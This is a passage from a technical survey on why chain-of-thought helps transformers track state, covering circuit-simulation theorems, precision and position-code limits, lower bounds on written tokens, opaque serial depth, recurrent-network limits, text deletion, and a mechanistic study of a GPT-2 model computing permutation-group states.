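- e(n) is the number of bits for the exponent, which lets a number cover a wider range. It is 0 for fixed-point numbers.

Their main theorem is

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1, 0]

where T(n) is any polynomial and SIZE[T(n)] is the class of problems that circuits with a number of gates proportional to T(n) can solve. In words, a transformer can replace each gate with a written token, using a fixed number of bits per number and vectors whose length grows with log n. The vectors have to grow because, with a fixed number of bits per entry, short vectors can't give every position its own code.

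In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate at a time. For example, a circuit might have two inputs, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, with gate 3 computing "not x₁" and gate 4 computing "x₂ and gate 3". The position code at position 2 specifies that the next gate is a NOT gate whose input is at position 1. Attention retrieves the 0 from there, and the feed-forward block turns it into a 1, which the model writes at position 3. The code at position 3 specifies that the next gate is an AND gate whose inputs are at positions 2 and 3. Both contain a 1, so the model writes 1 at position 4, which is the circuit's output.

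The transformer needs only a fixed number of layers, even if the circuit is very deep and each gate depends on the one before. A circuit that simulates a finite automaton needs a number of gates proportional to the number of updates, so the theorem also shows that a transformer can track S5 with linearly many tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues think the theorem explains an earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that a model that writes a row of dots before its answer does no better than one that answers directly. Dots take up as many tokens as a chain of thought, but they don't carry the output of any gate back to the first layer.

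The position codes in this proof contain the circuit's entire wiring. A longer input needs a different circuit and so different codes, and the definition of CoT allows a different transformer for every input length. The theorem therefore doesn't provide one model that works at all lengths. If a computer program must also be able to generate the parameters for each length efficiently, polynomially many tokens give exactly P, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's result.

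### Four problems with and without written steps

Li, Liu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on four problems, using the same three formats as for the swaps: the answer only (*base*), intermediate results after the input (*cot*) and intermediate results beside the input tokens (*hint*). The hint and cot models trained on the same intermediate results, so extra information in the labels is less likely to explain the difference.

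| Problem | Intermediate results | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 7 | the running sum | shallow hint models did well at moderate lengths, and cot models did much better on long inputs |
| Composing permutations of five objects | the permutation so far | only cot models solved it, while the others mostly stayed near 20% |
| Squaring a number repeatedly, modulo a prime | each square | hard to learn without written steps, but cot models solved it even with one layer |
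| Evaluating a circuit | the value of each gate | cot models did best, especially with few layers |

On the permutation task, a model that guesses a digit from 1 to 5 is right 20% of the time. In repeated squaring, a model that starts from 3 and works modulo 11 writes 9, 4 and 5, because 3² = 9, 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 4, and 4² = 16 leaves 5. Cryptographers conjecture that no fast parallel method exists for a version of this problem with large composite moduli, but the conjecture doesn't cover this experiment, which used primes below 1,000.

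Addition modulo 7 is in TC0, so the theory doesn't imply that it needs written steps. It is also the problem on which hint models came closest. This supports the idea that writing helps most when the steps depend on each other.

During the test, the researchers gave the chain-of-thought models the correct intermediate results instead of letting them write freely, and counted a success only if the model predicted every token of those results correctly. A model that passes this test would also have written the whole chain correctly by itself, as long as it always picked its most likely token.

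It is harder to say why the models without written steps failed on permutations. Li, Guo and Andreas trained 12-layer models that learned to track 100 permutations in a single pass, with training labels much like the hints here. Li, Liu and colleagues spelled out each permutation in seven tokens, varied the number of layers and used a different training setup, any of which may account for the difference. The 20% result shows that their models didn't learn the task without writing, but it doesn't rule out that a model of the same size could. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained a new model for each input length, so the results don't show whether one model can handle inputs longer than those it was trained on.

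### What "arbitrarily long" requires

A model that writes down its states no longer needs more layers to track more updates, but something else still has to grow, and what grows depends on the construction.

| Construction | What stays fixed | What grows with the length |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | number of layers and weights | bits of precision |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | number of layers, bits of precision | vector length, number of position codes |
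| Li and Wang | number of layers and weights, bits of precision | context window, with position codes adjusted by a formula |

The last row refers to *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025). In all three, the text the model can read also has to get longer.

The fetching step needs more precision as the sequence gets longer. When a model fetches the second of three swaps, the scores of 1 and 0.990 are far enough apart. When it fetches the thousandth of many updates, the right one still scores 1, but the next one scores about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹³. Telling them apart takes around 41 bits if the model stores the scores as plain fixed-point numbers. At a million updates, it takes around 81. The requirement grows slowly, by about four bits each time the length doubles, but real models use a fixed number of bits.

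Transformers often store each number in 16 bits. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that the 16-bit format of Meta's Llama 2 cannot represent 257, because the next number after 256 is 258. Llama 2 can read 4,096 tokens, but they say it can't average exactly over 257 tokens. This rules out the exact averages in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof well before the context is full, though a trained model may find updates in some other way.

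The model also needs to distinguish positions in the text. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) describes two simple ways position codes can run out. If training sets a separate code for each of the first N positions, there is none for position N + 1. If the code is the position number itself, it eventually exceeds the model's precision. Rotary codes, which represent positions as angles, have a related problem. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that with finite precision the angles eventually repeat, so distant positions look the same.

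Explicit position codes aren't strictly necessary. Merrill and Sabharwal's averages supply the positions without them, and Li, Mao and Teng (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, remove even the need to locate tokens. Their model attends only to a sliding window of recent text. It can identify the token that has just dropped out by comparing whether each kind of token occurs an odd or even number of times before and after the window moves. But their method for computing these parities again uses logarithmic precision.

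In the basic construction, both the updates and the written states have to fit in the context. With one token per update and one per state, 1,000 updates take up about 2,000 tokens. Li and Wang show that for long computations the window only has to be as long as the input or the memory the computation uses, whichever is longer. Their transformer treats the window as a queue, reading the oldest token and writing a new one at the end, and copies forward whatever it still needs. This saves space but requires writing many more tokens. If a Turing machine uses 1,000 cells for a million steps, a window on the order of 1,000 tokens is enough, but the model may have to write about a billion. A later paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), greatly reduced the number of tokens per step.

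All these proofs also assume that the model applies the rule correctly every time, since it treats the last state it wrote as the true one. Applying the rule includes fetching exactly one update, but real models use *softmax* attention, which gives every position some weight. With the scores from the swap example, 0.949, 1 and 0.990, softmax would weight the three swaps almost equally unless the model first multiplied the scores by a large number. For the thousandth update, that number would need to be at least on the order of 10¹³.

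Qiao and colleagues turn this into a general limit. In a fixed softmax transformer with L layers, changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens changes the output by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, which goes to zero as the text grows. Changing a single swap changes the final order of a row of objects, so for any fixed margin, there is a length beyond which the model can't always score the correct token above the others by that margin. Their model leaves out layer normalization, which can magnify small differences, so the result doesn't carry over directly to most real transformers. The limit also matters only for extremely long texts. With 12 layers and the constant set to 1 for illustration, the bound drops below 1 only at about 5 × 10¹⁷ tokens.

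Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine, which seems to contradict this. The two results are probably compatible, because Qiao and colleagues require a fixed margin between the correct token and the rest. Without that requirement, the margin can shrink as the text grows, as long as the model has enough precision to detect it. A survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, lists the result by Jiang and colleagues under logarithmic precision.

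### Do the theorems apply to trained models?

A theorem that a transformer can solve a problem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. The limit on a single pass may also matter only for sequences longer than anyone will use. The proofs above therefore may not explain why chain of thought helps real models.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, provide good evidence for part of this objection. They compared the predictions of seven theories with what transformers learn to do in a single pass. In one experiment they trained four-layer models on 19 tasks, with inputs of up to size 256, and counted a task as learned if accuracy stayed above 90% as the inputs grew. Given standard conjectures, TC0 rules out two of the tasks, and the models learned neither. They also learned only 8 of the 17 tasks that TC0 allows.

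Across the seven theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. Altabaa and colleagues explain that predictions of ease often rest on hand-built constructions, which training won't necessarily find. The theorems about written states are predictions of this kind. A correct prediction of failure can still have the wrong explanation. On parity, for example, the models couldn't even fit their training data, which suggests a problem with training rather than a limit on what the architecture can express.

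The best way to answer the skeptic is to consider the limits and the constructions separately. No training method can find weights that don't exist, so a proven limit on transformers also applies to trained ones, at least at some input length. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same distinction, and state that their constructions don't directly imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps well. The four experiments above provide some evidence about what training can achieve, and Zhang and colleagues looked for the algorithm inside models that had learned to track states in writing.

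Some of the theory also covers learning. Jiang and colleagues prove their result for "length-generalizable" transformers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) takes this to mean that an idealized learning procedure would find the right solution from examples of limited length. This goes further than showing that suitable weights exist, but real training differs from the idealized procedure.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study gradient-based training on the task of finding the parity of a subset of the input, for example 8 out of 16 digits, when the model isn't told which 8. They prove that a model trained only on final answers can't learn this in a reasonable number of steps when the subset grows in proportion to the input. The proof allows for tiny worst-case errors in the gradients, so it doesn't show that ordinary training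 always fails.

Intermediate steps make the task easy to learn. For 8 digits, the model combines the digits in four pairs, then the four results in two pairs, then the last two results, for a total of seven two-digit parity problems. If the training data includes the correct result of each, a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single gradient update. Kim and Suzuki built the rule for combining two digits into the feed-forward block, like the lookup table in the swap example, so the model has to learn only which two positions to read at each step.

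Parity is in TC0, so a transformer can represent it without writing any intermediate steps. Written steps help here because they split one problem that provides almost no training signal into several that each provide a clear one. A trained model may therefore do better with a chain of thought because the steps made the task easier to learn, even if its layers could have done the whole computation.

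## How many states must be written and how they are read back

Writing down every state works, but it takes a lot of computation. At each state, attention compares the current position with all the text so far, which adds up to roughly 1.5 million comparisons per attention head for 1,000 updates. A recurrent network that could hold the state would read each update only once. Using text as memory takes computation for both writing and reading, and a model can try to reduce either.

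### A lower limit on written steps

The constructions so far show that one written state per update is enough to track any finite automaton, but not that a model needs that many. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that for parity the number of written tokens must grow in proportion to the number of digits. Their proof doesn't rely on TC0 and NC1 being different, but it applies to a simplified transformer with *unique hard attention*, in which each attention head reads only the single highest-scoring position.

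This needs a proof, even though every digit matters and a head reads only one, because which digit the head reads depends on the text. For example, a single head can detect whether a million digits include a 0 by giving every 0 a higher score than any 1. The proof has to rule out such methods for parity.

The proof works by fixing some of the digits in advance so that the heads attend to them. If a head favors 0s, for example, putting 0s in the few positions it ranks highest keeps its attention there whatever the other digits are. Amiri and colleagues show that this can be done for all the heads at once while leaving most digits free. Each activation then depends on at most a fixed number of the free digits, however long the input is. Fixing the digits that the first written token depends on determines that token, and repeating this for each later token eventually determines the answer.

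Suppose, for illustration, that the input has a million digits and the model writes 1,000 tokens. Suppose also that fixing 100,000 digits diverts the heads' attention from most of the others, so that each written token depends on at most 100 of the remaining digits. Fixing another 100,000 digits then determines all 1,000 tokens, including the answer. Changing any one of the 800,000 digits still free changes the parity but not the answer, so the model must be wrong on some inputs. It can avoid this only by writing more tokens as the input grows. A larger vocabulary doesn't help, because the proof relies on how many digits each token depends on, not how much information the token could carry.

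Multiplication has a similar limit. To find the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers, a hard-attention transformer must write at least on the order of N tokens. The school method takes about N² tokens. Amiri and colleagues describe a method based on the Fourier transform that computes the whole product in about N log N tokens, close to the limit.

To simulate a finite automaton, a hard-attention transformer needs either no written tokens or a number proportional to the input length. It needs none if the automaton is in AC0. This class is smaller than TC0, and its constant-depth circuits have AND and OR gates but no threshold gates. Tracking five objects requires a number of tokens proportional to the input length because it includes parity, which is not in AC0. If each update either swaps places 1 and 2 or leaves the row alone, the final order shows whether the number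 of swaps was odd or even.

Hard attention leaves out averaging, which ordinary transformers can use to count. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, a 2026 paper on mixed architectures, notes that some softmax transformers of fixed depth can compute parity without writing anything, given suitable position codes. The lower limit therefore doesn't hold for every kind of transformer. It also concerns the worst inputs, not typical ones. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model could learn to solve these problems with far fewer written tokens.

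A different simplification reverses the result for parity. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that while the model produces one token, only a fixed number of bits summarizing the earlier text, and a fixed number of its tokens, can cross any point in the text. Parity is easy under this limit because one bit summarizes everything before that point. Tracking five objects is also easy, since seven bits can record any of the 120 rearrangements. But deciding whether a sequence has more ones than zeros requires written tokens in proportion to the sequence's length, because the running count outgrows any fixed number of bits.

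This second model puts no limit on the computation on either side of the cut, so it doesn't account for the limited number of layers that makes state tracking hard for transformers. Its predictions still fit some behavior of deployed models. On three tasks that are hard by its definition, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote a number of reasoning tokens roughly proportional to the input size, and models did much worse when their token budgets were too small. These results don't establish that the models needed so many tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues note that the models often wrote substantially more than the lower limit requires.

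### Writing every b-th state

Although the number of written states must grow in proportion to the number of updates, a model can write far fewer states than updates, for example by writing only every tenth state. The maximum spacing between written states depends on how many updates the model can combine in a single pass. L rounds of an associative scan cover 2ᴸ updates, so each additional layer halves the number of states the model must write.

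| Layers used for the scan | Updates per written state | States written for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 |
| 9 | 512 | 2 |

These are ideal figures. A real model also needs layers to find the last written state and apply the combined update to it.

Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) tried an early version of this idea, which they call *block chain of thought*, in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process whose state an observer can infer only from its outputs. Two of their tasks resemble the swap example. In one, each input moves the state along a fixed cycle, and in the other, each input multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix. Transformers with one to seven layers learned to give the state at every position. On tasks like these, the length they could handle roughly doubled with each added layer, as expected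 if they were using a scan.

For block chain of thought, the researchers fed the model's predicted state back in as input after every b updates. They set b to 8 or 12, about half the length that the shallow models could handle accurately in a single pass. A three-layer model on the cycle task and a four-layer model on the matrix task then reached length 60, which neither had managed before. The predicted state was a list of numbers, so this was not quite a chain of thought in words.

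Feeding states back once per block takes much less training time than doing so after every update, because the model needs only one pass per block. If a pass over n positions takes n² units of time, training on a sequence of 60 positions takes 3,600 units without feedback, 7,920 with feedback every 12 updates, and 73,810 with feedback after every update. But the method needs training data that reveals the states. On another task, the data rarely revealed them, so Hu and colleagues had no useful states to feed back and did not expect the method to help.

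Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity with some steps missing from the chain of thought. On sequences of up to 500 digits, the models succeeded when the chain contained at least about every third running parity, and did worse when it contained fewer. When the researchers replaced the steps with dots, the models did much worse, even with far more dots than digits. This result matches their theory, in which the number of dots needed for parity grows faster than any polynomial.

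A model can also start by writing every step and learn to do without them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this for the parity of an unknown subset of k digits. The training procedure removes the written steps in chunks whose sizes grow geometrically, so it takes log₂ k stages, or three for 8 digits. The paper proves that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn the task this way from a polynomial number of examples. The model then computes each halving of the problem in its layers instead of writing it out, so it generates fewer tokens but needs enough layers to do the computation.

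### How much can happen between two tokens

The number of layers only roughly measures how much a model can do without writing, because one layer can contain many operations that depend on each other. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a finer measure called *opaque serial depth*. This is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can carry out without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token.

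Depth here is the number of successive steps a network takes when it is described as a circuit. Adding, multiplying or comparing two numbers counts as one step, and so does applying a simple function to one number. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9: two steps for the first hidden layer, four for the second and three for the output.

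Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure one circuit that certainly works, which gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, with T as the number of tokens in the text, they get these bounds:

| Model | Upper bound | At the longest text allowed |
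|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The smallest model may not be able to track 4,490 swaps in a single pass, because each step is a small piece of arithmetic and one update may take many steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure, in which a standard layer accounts for about 82 steps if the vectors have 4,096 entries and the text has 131,072 tokens. A model that applied one update per layer would use about 82 steps per update. The bound may also be higher than the true depth, and the model may not have learned to use all the depth it has.

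The bound also does not limit the number of updates. A scan covers 1,000 updates in ten rounds, and a suitable circuit can find the parity of any number of digits in two layers. The number of updates a given depth can handle depends on how well they combine.

The measure is more useful for comparing architectures. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 steps of opaque serial depth in the table above. In a recurrent network, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model feeds its final vector back in instead of choosing a token, and no one can read those vectors, depth grows in proportion to the number of times it does this. Among models with publicly available weights, Sheffield and colleagues found that their version of the measure correlated strongly with the number of layers. Exceptions include Kimi-K3, which has significantly more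 depth per layer.

### What recurrent networks cannot read back

A recurrent network can carry a state forward without writing it, but it cannot look back at the text, which limits what it gains from a chain of thought. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025) prove in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)* that if a recurrent network's memory grows more slowly than its input, it fails on simple lookup problems once the input is long enough, no matter how much it writes.

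Suppose a network with 500 bits of memory reads 1,000 binary digits and then a question about one of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences but only 2⁵⁰⁰ possible memory contents, so at least two sequences must leave the network with the same memory. If the question is about a digit where those two sequences differ, the network gives the same answer to both, and one answer is wrong. Writing more doesn't help, because everything the network writes after the question depends only on its memory and the question, which are the same in both cases. A transformer, by contrast, can attend to the digit in question.

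The order of five objects fits in seven bits, so this limit doesn't affect the swap example. It matters when the state grows with the input, as in a story with 1,000 boxes, or when the model needs facts in a different order from the one it read them in. For the second case, Wen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two of its nodes. The input lists the connections, and a transformer can explore the graph in writing, looking up each connection as it needs it. For a graph of n nodes, this takes a number of written tokens proportional to n. A recurrent network whose memory grows more slowly than n can't solve the problem, however many tokens it writes.

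The researchers trained small transformers and Mamba models, a modern kind of recurrent network, on graphs with 16, 32 and 64 nodes. Neither kind learned the task without a chain of thought. With one, the transformers consistently outperformed Mamba, whose accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew. When the models could write search queries and have the results added to their text, all of them reached almost perfect accuracy. Adding a single attention layer to Mamba also made it perform as well as the transformers.

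A test with ordinary text gave a similar result. Wen and colleagues took 350 questions that a transformer, a recurrent model and a mixed model could all answer from two relevant paragraphs, and added up to six other paragraphs. When the paragraphs were in random order, the recurrent model's accuracy fell the most. When the relevant paragraphs came last, all three models stayed about as accurate as before. The text was equally long in both versions, so length alone can't explain the drop.

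### Why the position of the trace matters

A transformer can attend to any earlier token, but it can't reprocess that token in light of later ones. If a model reads a list of updates and then writes a state, the vectors at the updates do not reflect that state. This does no harm in the swap example, because the model only needs to copy an instruction such as "swap 2–3". It could matter if the model needs the state to tell which parts of a long text are relevant.

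In *Trace as State*, Zou and Tang (2026) consider a reader that can read a sequence of updates only once, in order. If the reader knows the starting state, it only has to remember the current one, which takes b bits if there are 2ᵇ possible states. If it learns the starting state only at the end, it has to remember what the updates would do to every possible starting state, which takes b·2ᵇ bits in the worst case. That is 8 bits instead of 2 for four states, and 829 instead of 7 for 120 states.

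This worst case does not apply to the row of five objects, because any series of swaps is equivalent to one of only 120 rearrangements, and seven bits are enough in either order. A transformer also keeps vectors for all the earlier tokens. Zou and Tang present the argument as motivation for their experiments, not as a literal model of long-text tasks.

In the experiments, a model first answered each question about a long text five times, and the researchers kept its reasoning traces. They then ran the model again on the same text and traces, with the question at the end. The traces came before the text in one version and after it in the control. The researchers tested three models on graph problems, on finding earlier requests in a long conversation and on questions about a novel. Putting the traces first gave the better score in 26 of 27 comparisons.

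The largest gains came on problems where the model had to find the parents of a node in a long list of connections. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview got 29.2% exactly right at first, 43.0% with the traces after the list and 81.8% with the traces before it. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 66.4%, 83.2% and 100%. On the 20 questions about the novel, the order changed the score by only one or two percentage points.

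Zou and Tang ran other controls with the DeepSeek model. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for finding parents and for breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node.

| What the model read, in order | Parents | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| List, question | 29.2 | 31.6 |
| Question, list, question | 53.0 | 33.4 |
| List, question, list, question | 50.0 | 49.0 |
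| First answers, list, question | 45.4 | 35.4 |
| Traces from other problems, list, question | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| Traces, question | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| List, traces, question | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Traces, list, question | 81.8 | 58.8 |

The model did no better with the traces after the list than with the traces alone, so it seems to have gained little from the list. Traces from other problems made its performance worse, so not all reasoning-like text at the start helps.

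For finding parents, part of the gain probably comes from having the question early. Showing the question before the list raised the score to 53.0% without any traces, and the traces presumably reveal the question. The controls don't include a version with the question first and the traces last, which would have helped separate the two effects. On breadth-first search, showing the question first added under two points, so it explains much less of the gain there.

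Reading a text again in this way takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process all of it a second time, along with up to 50,000 characters from each of the five traces. Putting new material at the front also prevents the model from reusing the vectors it computed for the text the first time.

### Deleting text that is no longer needed

Most written states are useful only briefly. Once BCADE is in the text, a model tracking the swaps no longer needs BACDE, but attention still compares each new position with it. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets the model mark such text for deletion. The model writes one marker before a piece of working, a second between the working and its result, and a third after the result. A fixed rule then removes the working and the markers and keeps the result. Pieces of working can be nested, like function calls in a program.

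Deletion shortens the text the model has to read but doesn't reduce the number of tokens it writes. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with this rule can simulate a Turing machine that runs for T steps in S cells of memory. The transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to T, and its text never gets longer than a constant multiple of S. Up to constant factors, a computation of a million steps in 1,000 cells would require writing about a million tokens, with only about 1,000 needed at a time. Li and Wang's basic queue construction would also need about 1,000 tokens at a time, but it would write about a billion.

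Deletion can also greatly shorten the text in practice. Yang and colleagues tested it on logic formulas whose variables are each marked "for all" or "there exists", which a solver can check by trying values one branch at a time. For formulas with ten variables, deletion cut the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649. Small transformers with deletion solved all the test formulas of that size, compared with 73% for those with an ordinary chain of thought and 66% for those that answered directly.

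*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) studies a related method in which the model works from summaries of its earlier reasoning. In the paper's construction for ordinary chain of thought, the model's size has to grow with the logarithm of the computation's running time, but with summaries it grows only with the logarithm of the memory the computation needs.

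A model that deletes text may later need what it deleted. It then has the same problem as a recurrent network, since it can't look up a fact that is no longer in the text. One remedy is a separate memory that the model can access, which *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines with PENCIL's deletion rule.

### Is writing a poor substitute for recurrence?

Mozer and colleagues argue that written thinking is an inefficient workaround for a missing recurrent connection, one that uses up computation and space in the text. They want models to carry their state forward in their activations instead, as a recurrent network does. They point out that people keep track of many things, such as how two characters in a novel are related, without talking to themselves.

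In one example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash interpreted this as a river bank when asked about footwear, but when next asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues explain such errors with an earlier study of a smaller model, in which the right meaning of "bank" emerged only in deep layers, where the shallow layers at later tokens could not access it. Having the model write "this is a river bank" would solve the problem, but it seems a lot of work for such a simple fact.

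The lower bound for parity supports this criticism. As the input gets longer, a hard-attention transformer has to write more tokens to keep track of a single bit, which a recurrent network can carry from one digit to the next without writing anything.

But recurrence also has drawbacks, and Mozer and colleagues acknowledge the main one, slow training. A transformer can train on every position at once if its training examples already contain the correct states. It has to work step by step only when it generates the text itself. This advantage shrinks for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning requires them to write out their reasoning during training.

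The other drawback, which Wen and colleagues identified, is the inability to look back at the text. Mozer and colleagues say that transformers do so well despite their weakness at state tracking because they can look back, which often lets them turn the problem into a lookup. Transformers can also use shortcuts such as the scan, so they don't necessarily have to write many states to track many updates.

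A model can use both. Running the same layers several times isn't enough, because each new state still ends up higher in the stack than the last. But some newer recurrent layers, including a version of DeltaNet, can track states that a standard transformer can't and still train in parallel. Mozer and colleagues report that mixing a related kind of layer with attention gives a model more power than either has alone. For a small state, such as the order of five objects, carrying it in layers like these seems better than writing it out hundreds of times. A state that grows with the input would eventually outgrow any fixed memory, so the model would still need text or another searchable store.

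## Inside a model trained to write every state

The constructions by Merrill and Sabharwal and others show how a transformer could track a state by writing it down, but a trained model may do it some other way. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models to write every state, then examined one of them to find which parts computed the states. They wanted to know whether the model had learned the automaton itself or a shortcut that gave the same answers.

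### Three groups of 60 elements

The tasks were word problems in three groups. Each group has 60 elements, so there are 60 states and 60 possible updates, and a random guess is right one time in 60.

| Group | What an update does | In TC0? | Kinds of update kept apart in one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | adds a number modulo 60 | yes | 0 to 29; 30 to 59 |
| A4 × Z5 | rearranges four objects by an even number of swaps and adds a number modulo 5 | yes | those that first return to the start after 15 repetitions; all others |
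| A5 | rearranges five objects by an even number of swaps | only if TC0 = NC1 | cycles of three objects; cycles of five; all others |

A5 is half of S5. It doesn't contain single swaps, but its word problem is also NC1-complete.

The researchers first compared different architectures, all with one layer and vectors of length 512. They trained the models on a million sequences of each length, from 5 to 100 elements, and counted a test sequence as correct only if every state was right. The transformer that wrote its states and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, both learned all three groups at every length. An ordinary transformer that labeled each input token failed as the sequences got longer. Three variants handled longer sequences than the ordinary transformer but eventually failed too: one that ran its layer repeatedly, one with a recurrent connection, and one that produced contentless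 "pause" tokens before answering.

Zhang and colleagues say the writing model can track sequences of any length, but here it was tested only on lengths it had trained on. The failures are also weak evidence about deeper models. Li, Guo and Andreas's 12-layer models learned to track 100 permutations without writing. In *Ceiling of a Task*, which uses the same three groups, models without a chain of thought tracked about 8 elements of A5 with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

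High accuracy could still come from a shortcut that works out each state from the updates alone. To test this, Zhang and colleagues kept the kinds of update in the table's last column in separate training sequences, then mixed them freely in the test sequences. A method that relies on patterns across the whole input should fail on the new mixtures, but a model that combines the last written state with one update should still work, because the training data contains every transition. The transformer that wrote its states kept perfect accuracy on all three groups, while the LSTM failed.

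The LSTM had a harder version of this test because it labeled each input token, so it never saw different kinds of element together in training. The transformer saw them together because states and updates use the same 60 tokens and the written states include every kind. Zhang and colleagues report in their preprint that an LSTM trained to write its states did not learn the task at all. They also caution that the mixing test rules out only some shortcuts, so they then studied the model's internals.

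### From the update to the next state

For this they trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and vectors of length 768, on sequences of 2 to 20 elements. Each prompt in the patching experiments contained all the updates and the correct states up to some point, and the model had to write the next state, q. The replacement activations came from prompts with a different next state, q′, and the researchers measured the effect as

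IE = ½ [(P\*(q′) − P(q′)) / P(q′) + (P(q) − P\*(q)) / P\*(q)]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* the same probability afterwards. Suppose the replacement lowers the probability of q from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of q′ from 0.02 to 0.62. The effect is then ½(30 + 2) = 16. A component that makes no difference scores 0.

On A5, the same few components mattered at every step:

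1. At the position of the next update, the first layer's MLP turns the token into a form that later layers can use.
2. Attention carries this information to the position of the last written state.
3. The MLPs in the last few layers combine the update with that state and raise the score of the next state.

As in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the last written state is already the model's current token.

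Replacing the output of a single attention head had little effect, perhaps because several heads carry the same information. But attention is essential to the second step. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the update, the accuracy of a probe for that update fell from above 0.9 to nearly 0.

Some heads fetch the update directly from its position. Others read from the colon that separates the updates from the written states, where the model has gathered information about all the updates. The researchers suspect that these heads depend on the direct route to select the right update. The blocking experiment fits this idea, since the probe failed even though the colon was still available.

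The *logit lens* converts a vector inside the network into scores for possible next tokens, which can be used to measure what each MLP contributes. By this measure, most of the rise in the correct state's score came from the last three MLPs, and the final one alone contributed 72% on average.

### Neurons that favor the same state

An MLP adds up the outputs of many hidden units, or neurons:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ f(x · kⱼ) vⱼ

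Neuron j compares the incoming vector x with its pattern kⱼ, and the function f turns the match into an activation strength. The neuron then adds its output vector vⱼ, multiplied by that strength, to the residual stream. In the earlier lookup table for swaps, each neuron handled one combination of a row and a swap. A similar table for A5 would need 60 × 60 = 3,600 neurons, but one layer of GPT-2 small has only 3,072.

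The trained model seems to group the combinations by their result. Each next state results from exactly 60 of the 3,600 combinations, one for each possible last state. For each neuron, the researchers multiplied its activation strength on each combination by the score its output vector gives to the correct next state, and took the 60 combinations with the highest products. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 of these led to that state, compared with about one expected by chance. This assigned 90.0% of neurons in the last layer to a state, 79.6% in the layer before and 38.7% in the layer before that. For about 15.5% of the last layer's neurons, all 60 combinations led to the same state.

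These figures probably overstate how selective the neurons are. Twelve out of 60 is a low threshold, and even a neuron that was equally active on all 3,600 combinations could get a perfect match if its output vector favored one state over the others.

Zhang and colleagues also checked which neurons were most active at each step. In the last layer, 79.7% of them were assigned to the correct next state, but they made up only 25.3% of that state's neurons. The researchers take this to mean that the model can use different neurons for the same state at different steps.

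### Measuring the automaton

What an automaton does next depends only on its current state and the next input, however it reached that state. Zhang and colleagues turned this into two measures of the neurons' activity. Let N(p) be the set of neurons that are active on prompt p. For two prompts p and p′ with the same next state,

Compression = |N(p) ∩ N(p′)| / |N(p) ∪ N(p′)|

which is the number of neurons active on both prompts, divided by the number active on at least one. For two prompts with different next states,

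Distinction = 1 − |N(p) ∩ N(p′)| / |N(p) ∪ N(p′)|

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Here is an example with invented neuron numbers:

| Prompt | Last written state | Update | Next state | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | move the first object to third place | BCADE | 4, 9, 17, 30 |
| 2 | CABDE | move the third object to first place | BCADE | 4, 9, 17, 52 |
| 3 | ABCDE | move the third object to first place | CABDE | 6, 17, 41, 58 |

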